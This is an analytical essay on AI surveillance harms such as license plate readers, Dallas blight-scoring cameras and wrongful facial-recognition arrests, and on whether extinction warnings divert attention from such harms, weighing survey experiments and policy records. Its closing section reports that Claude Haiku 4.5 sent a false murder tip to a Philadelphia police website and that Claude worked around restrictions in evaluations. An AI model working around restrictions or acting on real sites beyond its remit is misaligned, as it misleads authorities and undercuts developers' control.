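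Some of the harm comes from mistakes. The Institute for Justice (2026) lists 37 incidents involving innocent people, including a couple in Lexington, Kentucky, whose home police approached with guns drawn in the middle of the night after a Flock camera made an error. License plate readers can also cause harm when they work correctly. In *Big Brother on Wheels*, Wright (2026) notes many documented cases of officers tracking people they didn't suspect of any crime, including ex-wives and ex-girlfriends.

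Wright also reports that more than 200 cities and counties have cancelled contracts with Flock since August 2021, 166 of them in August 2026. The backlash is some evidence against the idea that luxury surveillance makes people accept imposed surveillance, since it came after years of smartwatches and doorbell cameras. However, Gilliard told Navaroli that more resistance was inevitable as people came to understand the technology.

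Dallas is closer to his prediction about unwatched footage, though it isn't his example either, and its system recognises objects in images rather than generating anything. Since April 2026, cameras on the city's garbage trucks have photographed homes, and software has checked the images for overgrown gardens, broken windows and other code violations, giving each flagged property a "blight score" from 1 to 4. City staff review the results before anyone acts on them, but the software determines which homes they look at first, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *Dallas AI blight score*. By September it had flagged more than 21,000 properties. Brown (2026), in *AI-powered cameras on Dallas trash trucks result in almost 4,000 notices*, also counted 57 citations, or about one for every 70 notices.

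The postcodes with the most flagged violations were concentrated in the poorer south of the city. The software may be flagging those violations accurately, because poorer people have more trouble paying for repairs. But an accurate system can still penalize mostly the people least able to pay, which is why councilmember Chad West warned of "a tax on the poor". City Detect, the company that supplies the cameras, replies that it photographs only what is visible from the street, blurs faces and number plates, keeps its images out of police databases and earns nothing from citations. These safeguards protect privacy but do little to address West's objection. The council planned a hearing for December.

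### Crimes solved, and other reasons to be watched

The main argument for these systems is that they help solve crimes. Sometimes the police have only a blurry photo or a number plate, and a good lead may stop someone who would hurt more people. Counting only wrongful arrests leaves out the cases where surveillance helped. Gilliard replied at UVA Law that if surveillance worked, the UK, with all its cameras, "would be the safest place in the world". That isn't a good test, because we would need to know how much crime the UK would have without the cameras.

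Gilliard is more convincing when he asks where the cameras point. He says that wage theft and other white-collar crime far exceed shoplifting, yet nobody points cameras at employers. He also warns that giving doorbell cameras to victims of domestic violence can backfire, because abusers often use the devices to terrorise their partners.

People usually wear trackers for their health. Gilliard answers that the research he has read finds no strong link between the devices and better health, and that they make people anxious. He told Navaroli that you could go for your walk and get to bed on time, and you'd be fine. "Most of us will," he added. This leaves out people with a heart condition that a watch might catch. His other argument, which applies even to them, comes from a 2022 Atlantic essay quoted in IAPP's *Op-ed* (2022). He wrote that to buy these products is to "tacitly support their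 associated harms", since employers, governments and stalkers use the same devices against other people. A heart patient could reasonably answer that the remedy is to restrict the employers and the stalkers.

Surveillance can also help clear an innocent person, as it might have done for Robert Dillon, the crabber in the ACLU's Florida lawsuit. After a false facial recognition match, police suspected him of a crime at a restaurant five hours from his home. They searched a licence-plate database and found no trace of his car near the restaurant. According to ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach*, they omitted this result from their application for the warrant.

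## The claim that extinction warnings divert attention, and how it has been tested

According to the distraction argument, cases like Robert Dillon's would get more attention if fewer people talked about extinction. This is a causal claim, so in principle it is testable. In 2023, when most of its advocates first made it, they and their opponents mostly just asserted their answers.

### How the critics put it

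Gebru, Bender and their two co-authors on the "Stochastic Parrots" paper made an early version of this claim in their reply to the pause letter, which blamed AI's harms on the people and companies already deploying it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reports that in June 2023 Gebru called talk of existential threats a diversion by the same people who were investing heavily in AI companies.

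Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, complained that month of "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" that people were using to "hijack attention" from what regulation needed to solve. In an interview with Fast Company Middle East, she compared people's reactions to chatbots with children telling ghost stories, when "suddenly everybody is terrified". Her list of neglected harms is close to Gilliard's. Meyer (2023), in *The A.I. safety debate isn’t just polarized—it’s worse than that*, reports that she named bias, disinformation and software that scans people's phones to get around encryption in a Berlin speech.

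The longest statement of the argument is Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, which Bender wrote in 2023 with Alex Hanna, director of research at Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). The harms they list include wrongful arrests, "an expanding surveillance dragnet", wage theft by management software, and discrimination in housing and health care. They argue that company laboratories and industry-funded academics publish "junk science" about how capable their systems are, which people who fear extinction then cite, and that regulators end up looking at "imaginary scenarios" as a result. One of their examples is OpenAI's reports on GPT-4, which outsiders could not check because the company would not describe its training data. The complaint about secrecy was fair, but it isn't evidence of what regulators would have looked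 at instead.

Others complained about who was being heard. Free Press' *Open letter to News Media and Policy Makers* (2023), dated 8 May, came a week after Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about AI. Hinton got interviews and requests for meetings, and told CNN that Gebru's concerns were not as "existential" as his. The 16 signatories, including Gebru, replied that the present risks are existential for a refugee who loses the right to asylum because of racism in border management. They asked journalists and policymakers to consult more people like themselves. Gilliard did not sign, but that is not evidence of his views, since the signatories wrote as "women and non-binary people of the global majority".

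By 2026 the critics were worried that their political allies were taking up extinction warnings. In their podcast episode *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*, Bender and Hanna (2026) watched clips of a panel on "the existential threat of AI" that Senator Bernie Sanders had held with Max Tegmark and others. Hanna was frustrated that Sanders mentioned data centres and labour only in passing, and said that policymaking about doom was "taking all the other oxygen out of the room". Her example was SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on catastrophic harms from the most advanced models, which she said had shut out policy on discrimination, labour protections and copyright.

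The episode also contains some evidence against the claim. Maréchal, a policy director at Northeastern University, had attended a press conference a few weeks earlier that Sanders held with leaders of unions for nurses, teachers, flight attendants and car workers, and thought he was mostly "really on point" about AI and labour. So Sanders was working on both labour and extinction risk that spring. Bender recalled that one of Senator Chuck Schumer's nine AI Insight Forums was devoted entirely to existential risk, which left room for other issues in the other eight. Sanders himself was complaining that the Senate had not seriously discussed extinction at all.

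### Gilliard and the rival for attention

Gilliard is linked to these critics mostly by shared reading and subjects. He told Navaroli that he follows DAIR's research, and he cited Whittaker when he talked about AI agents and surveillance. He also borrows Bender's comparison of generative AI with plastic. *Is the growth of LLMs like the growth of plastic?* (Carrigan, 2025) quotes Bender's own wording, which is about timing. Living without plastic now takes a great deal of time and money because so much depends on it. Generative AI is not yet so deeply built in, so she thinks refusing it now is "especially powerful".

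But Gilliard has a different explanation of why people ignore present harms. He says that when he describes what surveillance does to Black and brown people, trans people or people seeking reproductive care, listeners often say that it doesn't affect them, or answer "well, but I still need to get my packages". In this account, concern for the victims competes with convenience, not with fear of extinction. His remedy is to persuade comfortable people that these harms "eventually come for everyone". That would make sense even if nobody had signed an extinction warning, and the distraction argument belongs more to his allies than to him.

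### What the attention would otherwise have gone to

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Extinction warnings take up some of the attention of legislators, journalists and funders.
2. Their attention is limited, and they would otherwise have given some of it to present harms.
3. So present harms get less attention than they would have got without the warnings.

Nobody disputes that the warnings take up limited attention, but it is hard to establish whether that attention would otherwise go to present AI harms. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), researchers in Switzerland and Germany who are critical of the extinction warnings, write that resources spent on one future trajectory inevitably come from some other future or present issue. That is true, but the other issue might be unrelated to AI, such as farm subsidies. A legislator who starts to worry about rogue AI may also become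 more willing to regulate AI in general. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* takes roughly this view.

Suppose a legislature holds 10 hearings a year on AI, all about present harms. After the extinction warnings it holds 16, of which 12 are about present harms and 4 are about extinction. The share about present harms has fallen from 100% to 75%, but the number has risen by two. Critics of the warnings can cite the share and defenders can cite the number, but neither figure is enough to establish whether the warnings reduced attention to present harms. That depends on how many hearings on present harms the legislature would have held without the warnings. If the arrival of ChatGPT would have raised the number to 14 anyway, the warnings displaced two hearings. If it would have stayed at 10, the warnings may have added two.

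Nobody can observe that number, but Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, examined six real hearings that a Senate subcommittee held on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024. One was about the future of journalism and another was about election deepfakes, so extinction did not take over the agenda. But the 21 witnesses overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. If someone like Dillon was left out, the seat was more likely to have gone to an industry representative than to a philosopher worried about superintelligence. This fits the distraction argument less well than it fits the open letter's complaint about who gets heard.

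Hanna, Bender and Maréchal also think that the danger is made up. Bender said of artificial superintelligence that "it's never gonna happen". If she is right, any time spent on it is wasted, whatever that time would otherwise have gone to. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% might consider the loss of several hearings on present harms a good trade. So even if we could measure exactly how much attention extinction warnings divert, the two sides would probably still disagree about whether that was bad.

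### Three experiments with headlines

The best direct test is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in total: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

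The researchers assigned each participant to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read five about immediate harms such as bias, and a third read five about benefits. The fourth, a control group, read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing style would be the same across topics. Participants then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

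If extinction warnings distract people, those who read the extinction headlines should give immediate harms lower ratings than the control group does. The table shows the differences Hoes and Gilardi found, with a minus sign where the extinction group's rating was lower.

| Rating of immediate harms | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
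| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the +0.18 is statistically significant after correcting for the many hypotheses tested, and it counts against the distraction argument. The −0.42 just misses the usual threshold. It did not recur in the larger June study, so it may well have been due to chance, although the May study was also the only one with British participants. The extinction headlines did raise people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. So people seem to have taken in the headlines without worrying less about anything else.

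Hoes doesn't seem to have hoped for this result out of sympathy for the extinction warnings. She called them "sci-fi doom" when she announced it.

The experiments have limits. By 2024 the control group had already lived through a year of news about extinction, so the experiments measured the effect of five more headlines on people who had probably seen many already. Hoes and Gilardi also measured reactions only once, not over months of coverage. And participants rated catastrophic outcomes as having about the same impact as immediate harms, which is odd if they took human extinction literally.

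A bigger problem is that a participant can rate both bias and extinction nine out of ten, but a committee chair with time for only one hearing has to choose between them. The chair might care just as much about wrongful arrests as before and still hold the hearing on extinction. A foundation with a fixed budget has to make similar choices. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, similarly says that the result counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of present problems.

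### What governments and funders did

The evidence about institutions is patchier. Swoboda and colleagues rely on 2023 work by Grunewald, who looked at new policies, Google searches, the Twitter followings of AI ethics advocates, funding, and the parallel with environmentalism.

The main policy was President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023. It came five months after the Statement on AI Risk and still covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. The British government's AI Safety Summit a few days later is better evidence for the critics, since three of its four roundtables on risk were about extreme dangers. Grunewald argued that international summits naturally take up global problems, just as a climate summit discusses warming and not the loss of a local habitat. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, so present harms and extinction risk can also lose policy support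 at the same time.

After the extinction warnings, searches for Gebru, Bender and similar critics mostly held steady or rose, and the critics gained Twitter followers faster. The warnings may have slightly reduced searches for copyright, once Grunewald adjusted for general interest in AI. Funding for AI ethics also continued. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. It also gave DAIR $1.1 million over two years, after an earlier grant of $1 million over three years.

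These figures rule out a collapse, but they have the same weakness as the count of hearings. Interest in AI in general was rising in 2023, and the critics might have gained even more followers and money without the extinction warnings. Foundations also take months to decide on grants, so they may have decided on the August awards before the warnings.

The comparison with environmentalism is less reassuring than it looks. Concern about climate change has probably drawn some attention away from air pollution, which kills people now. But rich countries had largely dealt with their worst air pollution before they turned to the climate, and no country has dealt with wrongful arrests and biased software to the same extent.

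California in 2024 is a useful test because Hanna herself uses it as an example. Swoboda and colleagues point out that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which was about catastrophic risk, but signed several bills on present harms from deepfakes and fake content. Hanna could reply that deepfakes are not discrimination or labour issues, and that even a failed bill takes up staff and campaigners' time. But to show that SB 1047 prevented other policy, she would need to point to a discrimination or labour bill that failed because of it, and she didn't name one.

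Swoboda and colleagues examine the argument more formally. They list four effects that critics attribute to talk of existential risk: more investment in AI, policy debates dominated by executives, companies steering discussion towards the future, and politicians legislating for it. For each, they ask whether it is happening, whether the talk caused it, and whether it would take attention from present harms. They find little support for most of these claims. ChatGPT, for example, is a simpler explanation for the rise in investment. They accept that there are some trade-offs. Removing biased material from training data might help with discrimination but do nothing about a rogue system, so a developer with a limited budget would have to choose which problem to address.

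One of these authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, so readers might want a second opinion. The other side has interests too. Nick Clegg, when he was president of global affairs at Meta, made much the same complaint as the critics, that speculation about the future was crowding out current problems.

Bareis and colleagues, by contrast, argue that the extinction narrative is already changing policy. They cite Ursula von der Leyen's speech, Yoshua Bengio's appointment in October 2024 to chair a working group on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and SB 1047, which the Center for AI Safety helped to draft. These are good examples of the narrative's influence, but they don't show that it draws attention away from present harms. Bengio's appointment, for instance, did not require anyone to cancel a working group on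 discrimination.

Their American evidence is worse. They write that the ties between Peter Thiel, Marc Andreessen and Vice President JD Vance helped move existential risk to the centre of US policymaking. Andreessen is an odd example because, as Meyer reported in 2023, he published a long essay calling the position of people who worry about existential risk "non-scientific" and urging everyone to build AI "as fast and aggressively as they can".

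Extinction warnings don't seem to have been very effective at taking over public debate. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that campaigns centred on existential risk had not produced sustained mobilisation, and that people worry more when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. The findings give people campaigning on extinction risk a practical reason to talk about present harms as well. They are less relevant to legislators, since a few well-placed people can change a committee's agenda without public attention.

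### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

All these tests assume that we can sort AI's harms into present and future ones. In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam. Fortune reported in October that the police had called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic disclosed a wider set of such cases that month in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. In most of them Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. The company called the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

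This was a present harm, or nearly one. False information from software reached a big-city police force, and Gilliard's work on facial recognition is largely about what can happen after that. But AI safety researchers worry about this kind of event too, because an AI system did something on a real website that its developers had not intended, and it took two months to come to light. In the invented legislature, a hearing on the Philadelphia tip could therefore count among the 12 or the 4.

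Some remedies would also address both present harms and existential risk. A law that made developers log what their agents do online and report incidents within days would help a person accused in a false tip, and it would help researchers notice a system slipping out of control. On the podcast, Maréchal rejected the idea that civil rights policies could also reduce existential risk, because she thinks the risk is imaginary, but she could still support this law. Other measures address only one of the two concerns, so a legislature with limited time has to choose between them. Limits on police line-ups would not stop someone from making a pathogen with AI, and tests for dangerous biological knowledge would not have kept Porcha Woodruff out of jail.
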